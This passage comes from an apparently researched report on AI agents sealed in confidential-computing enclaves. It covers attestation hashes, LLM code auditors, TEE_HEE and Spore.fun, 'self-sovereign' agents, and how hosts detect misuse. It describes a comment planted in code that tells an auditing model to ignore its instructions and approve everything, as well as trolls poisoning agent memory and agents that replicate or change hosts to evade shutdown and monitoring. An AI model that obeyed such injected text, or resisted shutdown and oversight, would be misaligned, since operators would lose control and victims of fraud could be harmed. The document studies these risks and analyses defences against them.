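The signers have to understand what they approve. Phala's *Multisig and Governance* warns that a popular signing tool does not check whether a compose hash means anything, and advises signers to compare the hash with the software release it came from. If they skipped this step, they would be approving a 64-character string without knowing which software it identifies.

A network that wanted to keep out harmful code would have to put somebody other than the deployer in charge of the list. The technology for this mostly exists. Phala runs a shared contract above the individual ones, and Zhou and colleagues note that whoever decides whether the key service releases an application's secrets controls that application's entire lifecycle. Chutes is closer still, since it runs only images that its own system has signed. But the signature shows who built an image, and an image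 from a trusted build system can still contain a harmful program.

### Where a hash is enough

A hypothetical service rewrites hospital letters in plain English. Its developers publish the source code, the prompt and the exact model file. The program accepts a letter, runs the model with that prompt, returns the result and deletes everything. It cannot open any other network connection.

A reviewer reads the source, confirms that it does this and nothing more, and then builds the program from it. If the build is *reproducible*, the same source produces the same file on any computer, so the reviewer can compare the hash of the result with that of the developers' image. The manifest must identify the image by this hash and not just by name. The model must also be identified by a hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests on AI models inside enclaves, includes hashes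 of both the code and the model's weights in the attestation. For the letter service, the developers could put the model file inside the image so that the image's hash covers it too. Finally, the reviewer computes the compose hash and adds it to the network's list.

If the developers later change one word of the prompt, the hash changes and the key service will not release the keys. The host knows what program it is running but cannot read any patient's letter, so for a program like this, the code can be inspected while the data stays private.

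*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies the same method to the routers that pass requests between users and the companies that run language models. Such a router can read everything it forwards. In the proposed design, its operator publishes each release in a public log, and a user audits and rebuilds the source before trusting the resulting measurement. The router does little except pass messages along, so one person, or that person's coding agent, can review its code. The review makes it harder for a malicious author to hide a flaw in the published source, but doesn't rule it out.

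A user of the letter service could also paste in a draft of a fraudulent email and ask for plainer wording. Checking the hash would not help against this. The damage would be small, though, because the program can only return text to the user and cannot send the email.

Reproducible builds take work because compilers often insert dates or file paths into their output. A compromised compiler can also insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. dstack's operating system has a reproducible build, but its developers chose a shortcut for the key service and the gateway. *Verifying TEE Applications* describes how an attested dstack machine fetches a specific version of the source, builds it and reports the hash of the result. This is easier for developers, but the check is only as reliable as the enclave, because a host who can forge attestations can also forge the record of a build.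 Anyone can test a reproducible build on an ordinary laptop, without relying on an enclave.

### Where a hash is not enough

The sample file on dstack's project page shows how easily the method fails. It starts vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, from an image labeled "latest", and has it load a model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reviewer could read all of vLLM's code, find nothing wrong and approve the hash of this file.

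The word "latest" is a movable label. Whoever controls the registry can attach it to a different image, which the virtual machine will download the next time it starts. zkSecurity found that the compose hash then stays the same and the attestation remains valid. Phala's documentation assures deployers that they cannot slip a new image past an old hash because a new label changes the manifest, but this is true only when the label changes. Identifying images by their hashes solves the problem, and Phala agreed to require it for production use. The model has a similar problem, because the file identifies it by name and the program downloads the weights after the machine has started.

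A network could require hashes for both, which would show exactly which software and model were running, but not what anyone had told the model to do.

Suppose the tariff agent uses an approved, general-purpose agent program that reads its task from a secret setting called INSTRUCTIONS. One deployer sets this to "compare electricity tariffs and email the customer a summary". Another sets it to "email these pensioners as if from their bank and ask for their passwords". Both deployments use the same images and model, and they have the same compose hash because it covers the setting's name but not its value. The host sees two identical manifests, each accompanied by ciphertext it cannot read. On accountability, *AI Identity* (2026) likewise concludes that no attestation can confirm that an agent's purpose is legitimate.

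The network could forbid secret instructions and require every task to appear in the manifest, but the agent could still read instructions from a web page, an email or a message from its user. Blocking all of these would leave something like the letter service, which is safe to approve because it can do so little. It would also remove the ability to act on things its programmers didn't anticipate, which is much of an AI agent's appeal.

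Strict approval has other drawbacks. It would exclude companies that want to keep their code private, which is one of the main reasons to rent an enclave. Each security fix would have to wait for a new approval, and Phala estimates that even a multisignature wallet lengthens an update from seconds to minutes or hours. Whoever approves hashes can also reject an unpopular newspaper's software, and people join open networks to escape that kind of power. A deployer who was refused could take the same container to a more permissive host, or install dstack on their own server.

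A network might get more from a hash by approving programs for the limits they enforce rather than the purpose they serve. An approved program could contain fixed rules that the instructions cannot override, such as a list of websites the agent may contact or a maximum number of emails it may send. The attestation would then prove that the rules were in force while the task stayed secret. Allen and colleagues suggest comparable limits outside the enclave, including spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it starts spending unusually fast. Most such limits would still allow a scam aimed at ten people, but they might prevent one aimed at ten thousand.

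### A model as the inspector

A reviewer cannot approve private code if its owner refuses to show the source. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) proposed having a publicly known language model read the code instead. During attestation, the model would check the private parts of a program against the user's concerns and report whether it found a violation. The paper calls the result a "soft guarantee".

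Allen and colleagues describe how to tie such a verdict to a running program. The owner loads the private code into an enclave that contains the auditing model. The model checks the code for known vulnerabilities, unsafe components and backdoors, and produces a score. The enclave signs the score together with the hash of the code. Later, a customer or a host can confirm that the score applies to a running agent by finding the same hash in the agent's attestation. The code never leaves the enclave, and the hash reveals nothing about it.

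Allen and colleagues see two obstacles to using zero-knowledge proofs instead, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The first is that a proof about a piece of code does not show that a given machine is running that code. The second is that nobody knows how to express a property as open-ended as "contains no backdoor" in the form such proofs require, whereas a language model can at least try to judge whether code contains one.

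*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) tested this kind of audit on private collections of code. The auditing model caught some plainly false claims in the owners' summaries. One summary described a complete program, but the source files were empty skeletons. Others named the wrong programming language or claimed successful test runs that had left no trace. These are mistakes or crude exaggerations, so the results are little evidence of how well the audit would work on code whose author has carefully disguised its purpose.

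Such an author can also insert a comment in the code that tells the auditing model to ignore its instructions and approve everything. *Agentic Witnessing* preserves evidence of this attack but does not prevent it. The enclave fixes the hash of all the files before the audit begins, so the owner of the private code cannot adapt the comment to the auditor's questions. The text of the comment also ends up in a signed transcript, which would help an investigator afterward if the owner let anyone read it.

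Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable these audits are and how to make them robust against code written to pass while hiding a backdoor. An attacker has a considerable advantage, because customers need to know which model does the auditing in order to trust it. If that model is public, the attacker can run it privately, revise the code until it passes, and submit only the final version. A secret or frequently changing auditor would be harder to test code against in advance, but customers would have less reason to trust it.

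Even a perfect code auditor could not distinguish the tariff agent from a fraudulent agent that runs the same code. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to read each set of instructions as it arrived. For an agent that takes directions from web pages and emails, that means reading everything the agent reads.

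## TEE_HEE and Spore.fun: agents that hold their own passwords and keys

The deployer of the tariff agent knew its secret key, so the energy company could not tell whether a request came from the agent or the deployer. The same doubt applied to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created in 2024 and gave an account on the social network X. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its fans launched a cryptocurrency that briefly reached a valuation of $1 billion. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes it as the first agent of its kind to manage its own account and wallet. But the AI company Nous Research pointed out that a person had to post its replies or look after its passwords. Followers could not check whether anybody was editing the replies.

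Members of Nous Research and of the blockchain projects Teleport and Flashbots built an agent called TEE_HEE to remove that doubt. It went live on X on October 29, 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, which calls it the first AI agent in a TEE.

### Locking the makers out

An agent can easily be the sole owner of an Ethereum account, because whoever has the private key controls the account. TEE_HEE's program generated the key inside its enclave and never sent it out.

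The X account took more work. X lets people reset a forgotten password by email or phone, stay logged in on several devices and connect other apps to their accounts. Each of these would have given the makers a way back in. They began by giving the program, which ran on an Intel TDX machine under dstack, the password to an email account with no recovery options. The program checked that there were none, then replaced the password with one it had generated inside the enclave. It did the same for the X account, made that email address the account's contact, removed the phone number, disconnected other apps and ended every existing login. Finally, it obtained an access token for posting through X's programming interface, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

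The program requested an attestation report immediately after changing the password, and the report included the name of the X account. The published code could produce this report only after taking over the account. Anyone could therefore rebuild the code, compare its measurement with the one in the report, and confirm that this program had changed the account's password while running on genuine Intel hardware. But the report could not show whether X or the email provider let somebody else in later.

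The code also contained a timer that would end the agent's exclusive ownership of the account. Seven days after launch, it would print the credentials to the debug log so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another agent. This was a sensible precaution for a first experiment, since a crash could otherwise have locked everyone out permanently. But a follower could have learned of the timer only from the makers' announcement or the source code, because a measurement is just a hash. Anyone else who could read the log, possibly including the host, would also have received the credentials.

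Exclusive ownership did not stop strangers from using the agent's name to launch a coin called $TEE, and both Phala and Nous Research had to explain that the agent's makers had nothing to do with the coin. Nous Research suggested a partial remedy: an agent would sign its messages with its private key, and readers would ignore any that lack the signature.

### Who still had power over it

The makers acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the single machine that ran TEE_HEE. Several other parties had power over it too. Some entries in this table are inferences from how such services normally work:

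| Party | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The host | When the machine sent traffic and how much | Switch the agent off |
| X | Posts, private messages and logins | Delete posts, suspend the account or give somebody else access |
| The email provider | Incoming mail, presumably including password-reset links from X | Possibly take over the X account |
| OpenRouter and the company running the model | Prompts and replies | Refuse requests or change the replies |
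| The makers, after seven days | The account credentials | Take the account back |

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes how Shade agents on the NEAR blockchain use several independent enclaves, all of which must approve a transaction. A host who breaks into one enclave cannot spend the money without approval from the others. However, any one of the hosts can presumably block a payment by going offline.

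### The company that runs the model

TEE_HEE's enclave held the agent's passwords, its memory and the program that controlled when it posted, but the language model that wrote the posts ran elsewhere. The enclave sent each prompt to OpenRouter, which forwards requests to companies that run models. Nous Research said it relied on OpenRouter to process the prompts faithfully.

This left a gap in the proof of autonomy. OpenRouter could have used a different model or returned text that a person had written, and the enclave would have posted it. The attestation would still have been valid, because it covered only the program that requested the text.

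It also gave outsiders a view of the agent that the host did not have. A language model does not remember earlier requests by itself, so the agent has to send its instructions, any relevant memories and the latest messages with each request. If the fraudulent agent that writes to pensioners used an outside model, its host would see ciphertext, but the model provider would see the instruction to pose as a bank and the draft of each email. The provider could also stop the fraud on several machines at once by closing the account that all the copies shared. A well-designed agent would keep its wallet key out of its prompts, so the provider could see what the agent was doing but could not take its money.

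A deployer can avoid this observer by running an open-weight model, such as a version of Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, inside the agent's own enclave. No other company then reads the prompts or can withdraw the model. But the deployer needs a confidential GPU large enough for the model and can't use models whose owners keep the weights secret.

In an intermediate arrangement, the agent sends its prompts to a model in another company's enclave. That company can refuse service but is not supposed to be able to read the requests. The customer may also be able to pay anonymously. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. A provider that can read requests can refuse harmful ones even if it does not know its customers, but it has little information to give the police.

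In 2025, agents still normally depended on outside services. One manager told Hu and colleagues that neither the models nor the logic connecting them ran on a blockchain, so the agents were not really decentralized. A game developer said most agents fail when somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services.

### Spore.fun: agents that had to earn a living

Two months later, on December 25, 2024, Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun, where agents, unlike TEE_HEE, were supposed to earn enough to keep running and produce successors.

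Each agent launched a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on popularity, on a site called Pump.fun. It promoted the coin on X, kept its credentials in an enclave and used its own funds to pay Phala for computing. An agent could reproduce if its coin reached a "fully diluted valuation" of $500,000. This valuation is the price of one coin multiplied by the total number that will ever exist, so it can be far more than people have paid for the coins. If there are a billion coins, the valuation reaches $500,000 when the last sale is at a twentieth of a cent. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and leave its remaining money to a common fund.

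A child agent inherited its parent's settings file with random changes, such as to how often it posted or how it phrased its prompts. All the agents used the same language model, so breeding never changed the model's weights. Under Spore.fun's rules, only AI could create AI, but *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that people who owned the parent's coin voted on proposals for the children's characteristics and purpose.

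In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, about 94% of them replies, and traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain. They also interviewed two core developers for an hour each. Phala staff supplied some of the data, so the study is partly the developers' own account.

The basic cycle worked. Agents launched coins, posted, and created a child when the valuation crossed the threshold. The second generation had two agents, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

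Traders caused the first serious trouble. The wallets that paid for new coins were public, so traders and their bots, known as snipers, could see a launch coming and buy the early supply. The enclave could not prevent this because it hid the agents' keys but not their transactions. The developers first had agents spread their money over seven possible launches and keep the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers who had put money into the abandoned coins complained. In the next version, an agent tried out launches at random, dropped any with suspicious buying and announced a coin's address only when trading looked normal.

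Other people changed what the agents said, because the program stored every mention and reply it received on X and used them in later posts. Trolls repeated an insult until an agent began repeating it too. A developer told Hu and colleagues about a similar attack, in which people wrote "Betty's token" so often that an agent treated the token as its own. Neither attack required breaking into the enclave, and neither changed its measurement, which is not affected by text that an agent reads after launch.

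Adam and Eve started with identical settings but soon disagreed. When a developer proposed adding traits from the community to their children, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and the randomness of the language model, not to any intention. The run included only one pair of agents and cannot be repeated, so it is weak evidence for anything more.

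X had its own controls on accounts. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for accounts using its developer interface, and introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts in April 2025.

The developers kept a kill switch too. One told Hu and colleagues that the server would automatically stop running an agent if the market value of its coin fell for two weeks. According to the field study, the developers could end any agent at will. Yet Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Sovereign Agents* that even the people who deployed Spore.fun's agents could not control or terminate them. The field study is more convincing on this point because it drew on interviews with the developers, who had also changed the launch procedure between generations.

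### Why people build them

*Trustless Autonomy* is the main study of what builders hope to gain. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking for referrals. They also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit whose speakers included Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. One researcher coded the transcripts by theme, and the others reviewed the coding.

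The builders' main motive was distrust of the people who would otherwise control the agents. In cryptocurrency markets, the creators of a coin sometimes sell their holdings suddenly and leave other buyers with the loss. One interviewee said that people trusted agents because no human held the keys needed to do this. Another argued for enclaves by asking how anyone who deposits money with an agent can know its developer has not left a back door.

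Some also wanted privacy and resistance to censorship, which attract people to open networks generally. Others wanted neutrality that outsiders could verify. For example, an agent that distributes grants can follow the agreed rules while everyone watches the payments on the public ledger, and no official is positioned to take a bribe. Hu and colleagues also describe a hope that communities could own agents jointly, often through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote on how to use shared money.

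These are substantial benefits, particularly for people with good reason to distrust whoever runs an institution. The study is better evidence of why builders want these benefits than of how often they occur, because nearly everyone in the sample developed, founded or researched such projects. Hu and colleagues did not set out to recruit people whom an agent had harmed or who had tried to stop one. One interviewee's confidence that AI will not trick people as humans do also looks misplaced, and the paper itself lists deception among the known faults of language models.

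The builders also had concerns. One ran an app on which agents published material that broke the community's norms and nobody could delete it. Another said it was technically very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good, since somebody might restart it. Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because an emergency switch brings back the human control that these agents are meant to remove. But several people could share that control. Interviewees suggested "counselors" who could veto unusual actions, or a group that could jointly freeze an agent. No member of such a group could use the switch alone, though the group could still make mistakes or abuse its power.

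Responsibility was just as unsettled. One developer, whose agent had become associated with a coin launched by somebody else, assumed that his team was still liable because it kept the agent running. Allen and colleagues find similar reasoning in the prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a service that obscured the origin of cryptocurrency. Those cases depended more on who maintained the service than on who wrote the original code. On that view, a developer who pays for an agent's server is easier to hold liable than one who released the code and had no further involvement. The law is much less clear about an agent that nobody directs and that pays its own bills.

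### What "self-sovereign" and "unstoppable" mean

Builders often call an agent self-sovereign when it alone holds its keys. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask for more. Their agent must work without supervision, obtain the money and computing it needs, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily stop it, and adapt when conditions change. They set out four levels:

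1. A person pays for the agent and can end it by switching off the program or withdrawing its credentials.
2. The agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account.
3. It can start copies elsewhere and continue when one host shuts it down.
4. It can also revise its own code and methods, test the changes and keep going as platforms respond.

For level 2, expected income has to be at least as high as total costs:

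expected revenue ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Level 3 depends on whether the agent can start copies faster than hosts and platforms remove them. If they remove three a day and the agent starts four, the group survives the loss of individual copies.

TEE_HEE would be at level 1, despite its private wallet. Spore.fun's original agent probably reached level 2 for a time. Having descendants did not raise it to level 3, because they ran on Phala's servers and Phala could have switched them all off. Qu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed. They added that projects like Spore.fun mostly relied on one source of income, meme coins, which made them vulnerable to changes in a platform's rules.

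Sealed keys are another obstacle at level 3. An agent can copy its code to a new host, but the copy also needs the wallet key, which dstack releases only if the application's contract allows it. If a person controls the contract, the agent needs that person's cooperation or a rule approved in advance, but an agent that controls the contract itself needs no one else's approval.

Money is another weak point. Qu and colleagues observe that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. According to Allen and colleagues, however, the new systems for payments between agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar. Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, can freeze their tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. An agent could hold a different currency, but its price would be volatile. The money may also lead back to a person. Qu and colleagues expect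 many early developers to share a wallet with their agents or take a cut of the income, since they would otherwise earn nothing from the agents.

They also warn that an agent rewarded for steady income may find that fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Their proposed safeguards include requiring agents to carry insurance, making their funds seizable, and watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power.

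### What exists and what people imagine

Several projects now advertise sovereign agents. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* lists Sovra, an AI cartoonist that is supposed to earn enough to cover its own costs. EigenCloud says both human and AI contributors help improve Sovra, so it does not meet the strictest definition either.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) addresses the gap left by TEE_HEE's reliance on an outside model. Suzuki's agent computes the weights of a small neural network from its private key and records a hash of them on a Solana test network. At every later step, the test network checks a cryptographic proof that the agent is still using the same weights. It rejected substitute weights, and the agent ran for 2.36 days with two restarts by its host. But the agent had only 416 weights, compared with billions in a large language model, and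 they were effectively random numbers, so a trained model could not get its weights this way. Suzuki acknowledges that whoever operates the single host can halt or seize the agent.

Allen and colleagues cite a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of the tasks leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of further acceleration. But an agent that can work alone for a long time will not necessarily try to survive a shutdown. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary from late 2026, discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents went rogue. The commentary does not call them sovereign, because they did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, but it predicts that truly sovereign agents will appear sooner or later.

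Some of the most striking descriptions are openly fiction. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine "feral" agents that keep trading after their owners die, and an Ethereum standard dated 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. Hu and Long's paper describes a website they built where people can draft instructions for an agent to follow after they die, but the site never activates an agent. Both papers cite Spore.fun as evidence that such agents are already possible, but neither mentions its kill switch. Botao Amber Hu co-wrote both, as well as the Spore.fun study, *Sovereign Agents* and *Trustless Autonomy*, so these papers do not independently confirm one another.

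*Sovereign Agents* treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, which is useful for comparing real cases. An agent is more sovereign the more strongly its underlying technology resists intervention. By that standard, TEE_HEE had very little sovereignty, since one person could unplug it.

Allen and colleagues call the most extreme cases *unstoppable autonomous agents*, which nobody can shut down. A person might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The survey cites experiments in which models copied themselves on the same machine, and others in which they failed to set up a complete copy on outside servers, partly because they struggled with identity checks. The experiments on outside servers tested models from early 2025, so they don't show what current models can do. Identity checks would also not be much of an obstacle on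 a permissionless network.

Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect such an agent, or shut it down when no single party has the authority to do so. An agent that posts in public, pays in traceable coins and uses an outside model leaves evidence with several companies. If it instead runs its own model in an enclave and contacts its victims privately, no outside model provider can notice its activity, and an investigator may have little evidence besides the victims' complaints, the payments and whatever the host can observe from outside the machine.

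## Experiments on what a host can tell without looking inside

How much inspection an enclave prevents depends on how closely hosts inspect ordinary machines. Google Cloud says its Virtual Machine Threat Detection service runs in the hypervisor and scans each virtual machine's memory just after the machine is created and then every 30 minutes. The service also copies the disk at least once a day and searches the copy for known malware. In memory it looks for cryptocurrency miners and for rootkits, which are malicious programs that tamper with the core of the operating system. To find miners, it compares program names, processor use, hashes of memory pages and the machine code itself with known patterns.

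A phishing agent would probably pass all these checks. Its software would be an ordinary language model, an ordinary agent program and a library for sending mail, none of which is malware. Google's overview mentions no scan of GPU memory, where most of a large model's computation happens. The service exists to protect customers from intruders, so it reports its findings to the customer, who can switch it off, even if that customer is the fraudster.

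The scans do not cover confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* presents this exclusion as both a promise to customers and a technical limit.

An older study, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), assessed how computing providers could help enforce AI rules. It found that they could probably verify customers' identities and recognize very large training or inference jobs, and could easily close accounts. But they could not check the particular code or data in a job without looking at it directly, which the industry's privacy norms discourage.

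An ordinary host therefore relies mainly on account details, payments, network traffic and outside complaints to catch a customer who sends phishing mail. The host still has all of these when the agent runs in an enclave, but it can no longer follow up a complaint by reading the agent's instructions.

### Malware that scanners cannot read

Researchers first worried about this loss on personal computers. In *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) considered a user with up-to-date antivirus software who installs a harmless application, such as a game, that relies on a third-party SGX enclave for copy protection. The antivirus software cannot read the enclave. Intel's approval process offered little protection because Intel approved developers' signing keys, not individual enclaves. A developer could also distribute a harmless-looking enclave that downloaded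 encrypted malicious code after launch.

Schwarz and colleagues built a prototype SGX enclave that escaped its restrictions and acted with all the powers of the surrounding application. Skeptics had argued that an enclave has to ask the application to open a file or a network connection, so anyone who inspected the application would know the worst the enclave could do. Malware like the prototype could encrypt the user's documents for ransom or send phishing mail in the user's name. It could also keep the ransom key inside the enclave, where victims' file-recovery tools could not reach it.

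An agent in a confidential virtual machine needs no such escape, because it has its own operating system and can open network connections like any other server. The danger is also mostly to strangers at the other end of the connection rather than to the owner of the computer. Schwarz and colleagues mentioned two proposed defenses, examining an enclave before loading it and watching its input and output, and considered both too immature to use. Watching input and output is now the main defense left to a host, because everything a sealed agent sends still passes through the host's equipment.

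### What processor counters reveal

Processors have performance counters, which count events such as completed instructions and failed lookups in the cache, a small, fast memory. Hosts use these counters for billing, load balancing and sometimes security. *TEEcorrelate* (Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, for example, uses seven of them to detect a class of attack called Spectre in a service that runs customers' code unencrypted.

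In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) ran the same benchmark on an ordinary system and in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, which encrypts the customer's memory. The hypervisor could still observe 228 of the 335 performance counters they examined. They also cite earlier studies in which counters revealed cryptocurrency mining inside encrypted machines. Some providers restrict mining, so this is fairly direct evidence that a host can recognize a forbidden activity without reading memory.

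Mining is easy to detect, though, because a miner repeats one distinctive calculation for hours. A language model does nearly the same arithmetic whether the email it is writing is fraudulent or legitimate.

The counters can also reveal far more than a host needs to know. Gast and colleagues interrupted the virtual machine after almost every instruction and read the counters each time. They recovered all ten of the 4,096-bit private keys they tried, each from a single signature in under eight minutes. They needed only 31 guesses on average to find a six-digit login code, out of a million possible values. AMD had treated the counters as a minor matter, reasoning that customers want to hide their data but seldom their code.

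Chipmakers are now closing this channel. Intel already hides a TDX machine's counters from the host. AMD announced similar protection from Zen 5 on in *Performance Counter Side Channel*, and its later bulletin *SNPeek* lists that protection among the features it has introduced. Customers' keys will be safer, but hosts will lose a way to detect mining. Gast and colleagues warn that hidden counters also make it easier to hide malicious programs, which they consider a more realistic danger with confidential virtual machines than with SGX.

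Weissteiner and colleagues propose a compromise: giving the host less precise counters. The processor would update the totals only after, for example, every million instructions, and would add small errors of at most 1,024. The host could still see broad trends. They estimate that attacks that now take seconds or minutes would take from one day to more than two years. Chipmakers would have to build this into their processors. Even then, the host would learn what kind of computation was running but not its purpose.

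### Which memory pages a program touches

With the counters hidden, the host of a TDX machine can still track which memory the program uses. Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. The host has to manage memory for all its customers, so TDX lets it block a page temporarily. When the program next tries to use that page, it stops and the host learns which page it was. By repeating this, the host gets a list of the pages the program used, in order and with times, although their contents remain encrypted.

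A post on the Flashbots forum, *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, explains how a list of the memory pages a program uses can reveal a secret. Suppose a program uses pages 1 to 4 if a secret bit is 1, and pages 5 to 8 if it is 0. The host first runs the program with each value and records the pages. Later it compares a customer's run with the two recordings to learn the bit. The host could presumably also tell whether a known agent program was calling its mail tool or its search tool. If the code were private and the host could not run it, the host would have no recordings to compare.

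*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used a finer version of this method to recover the text of prompts. Before a language model processes a prompt, ordinary software converts each word fragment into a number by looking it up in a table. Different fragments lie at different places in the table, so the sequence of places corresponds to the text. The researchers combined the page list with measurements of the processor's cache, which narrowed each place down to 64 bytes. They then used another language model to pick the original prompt out of the recovered fragments.

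Hornetz and colleagues tried this on 500 one-sentence questions. With Llama 3.2 as the target, the recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original on average, and 287 questions matched exactly. With Gemma 3, the figures were 94.2% and 316. They point out that a confidential GPU would not have helped, because the lookup happens on the main processor.

A host that follows the rules therefore can't read prompts, but a skilled and determined host that breaks them sometimes can. The experiment's conditions favored the host. The target was one program, llama.cpp, running on a single processor core, and its vocabulary was public. The host first spent about six hours sending the program its own prompts to locate the table, and would have to repeat this whenever the program restarted. It couldn't do this with an agent that accepts no input from strangers.

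The agent's developer can also resist monitoring. Intel's short announcement *TDXRay* (2026) points developers to protections in the software inside the enclave. Hornetz and colleagues tested one such protection, a table that the program searches in the same pattern for every word. It made each lookup at least 50 times slower, but a lookup still took only microseconds. A program can also detect monitoring from a sharp rise in interrupted memory accesses, and an agent that did so could stop work or move to another host.

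A host does not know in advance which prompt belongs to a criminal, so it would have to read every customer's prompts to find one phishing agent with this method. This is a serious drawback because the method can also expose private data. In another test, Hornetz and colleagues gave the models 500 invented personal profiles and recovered complete credit card details from 79% of them with Llama and 94% with Gemma.

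### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Watching network traffic is easier and doesn't require interfering with the machine. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they generate it, and encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or timing.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer on the network between a user and a model service could pick out conversations on one topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked each one 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions, repeated the procedure with 28 models, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies.

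They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or advise reading that projection conservatively, and the arithmetic supports their advice. Their published percentages fit a test on about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. If a classifier finds a tenth of its targets, a single false alarm in a test of that size lowers the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to 2.3%, the figure they give for several models. A classifier that raised no false alarms in the test could still wrongly flag about one in 800 unrelated questions in the long run. At that rate, an observer who found a fifth of the targets would get roughly 60 false alarms for every correct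 one.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since made the attack harder by adding random padding to each piece of an answer. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques but does not stop the leak entirely.

A host would see the same kind of traffic if its sealed agent used an outside model that streamed its replies, or if the agent itself served a chatbot to the public. If the model runs inside the enclave and only finished emails come out, the host has no stream to measure. Knowing the topic of a conversation also does not establish its purpose, since a law student, a bank's compliance officer and a money launderer may all ask whether laundering is illegal.

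### A sealed agent that sends phishing mail

Suppose the agent that poses as a bank runs on a rented confidential GPU, with an open-weight model inside its enclave. Each day it writes 3,000 individualized emails to pensioners and sends them through a commercial mail-delivery company. The table shows what the agent's host could learn while following the rules. It is based on how such machines normally work, not on an experiment.

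| Source | What the host can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Encrypted connections to the mail company, with their times and sizes | Recipients, subject lines and text |
| GPU | Power use, in bursts before each batch of mail | Prompts and replies |
| Disk | Its size and how fast it fills | The address list and all other files |
| Launch files | The names of the software images and of the secret settings | The instructions |
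| Payment | The wallet that pays and the dates | The owner's name, unless somebody traces the wallet |

If the agent contacted the recipients' mail servers directly, the host would also see which servers they were. If it sent everything through a relay, the host would see only the relay.

Suppose a clinic rents the same kind of machine and runs the same images. Its agent reads patients' records and writes 3,000 personal appointment reminders a day. The clinic chose an enclave because the records are confidential. Every row of the table could look the same for both customers.

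The host could be fairly sure from these signals that a language model was running. The launch files may name a program such as vLLM, and the bursts of GPU activity before each batch of mail would be consistent with that.

Identifying the model is harder if the launch files do not name it. A host using the method of Hornetz and colleagues could try the public vocabularies of well-known models. But developers usually keep a model's vocabulary when they adapt it, so a match would identify the model's family without showing whether it is the original or a version trained to write scams.

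Nothing in the table shows intent. Even the text of the prompt might not show it, because some companies hire security firms to test their employees with fake phishing emails.

The host could still set a rule, for example to flag any sealed machine that combines bursts of GPU activity with heavy outgoing mail. If ten of 10,000 sealed agents send phishing mail, a rule that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 109 alarms, of which about 100 would be false. A host that shut down every flagged machine would cut off about 11 lawful customers for each fraudster.

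Complaints would improve these odds. Suppose that half of the phishing agents prompt a specific complaint from a victim or a bank, and that only one lawful agent in 1,000 does. If complaints and alarms are independent, the host could expect four or five phishing agents to have both a complaint and an alarm, and would find a lawful agent with both in about one round in ten. In practice complaints and alarms would not be quite independent, since a clinic that sends a lot of mail will also annoy more people.

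The host cannot check a complaint against the agent's outbox, as it could on an ordinary machine. But the mail-delivery company handles every message and can confirm whether the agent sent the one in question. The host can also ask the deployer for an explanation. The clinic could respond by moving to an approved program whose measurement shows that it can write only to registered patients, while a fraudster would probably leave.

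An agent that commits this kind of crime can still be recognized despite the enclave, but later and by other people, usually after the first victims have received their mail. Crimes without a victim who complains, or with no visible traffic, are much harder for the host to detect. An agent that used its sealed machine to design malware for a private buyer might send out only one small file a month.

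### After a seizure

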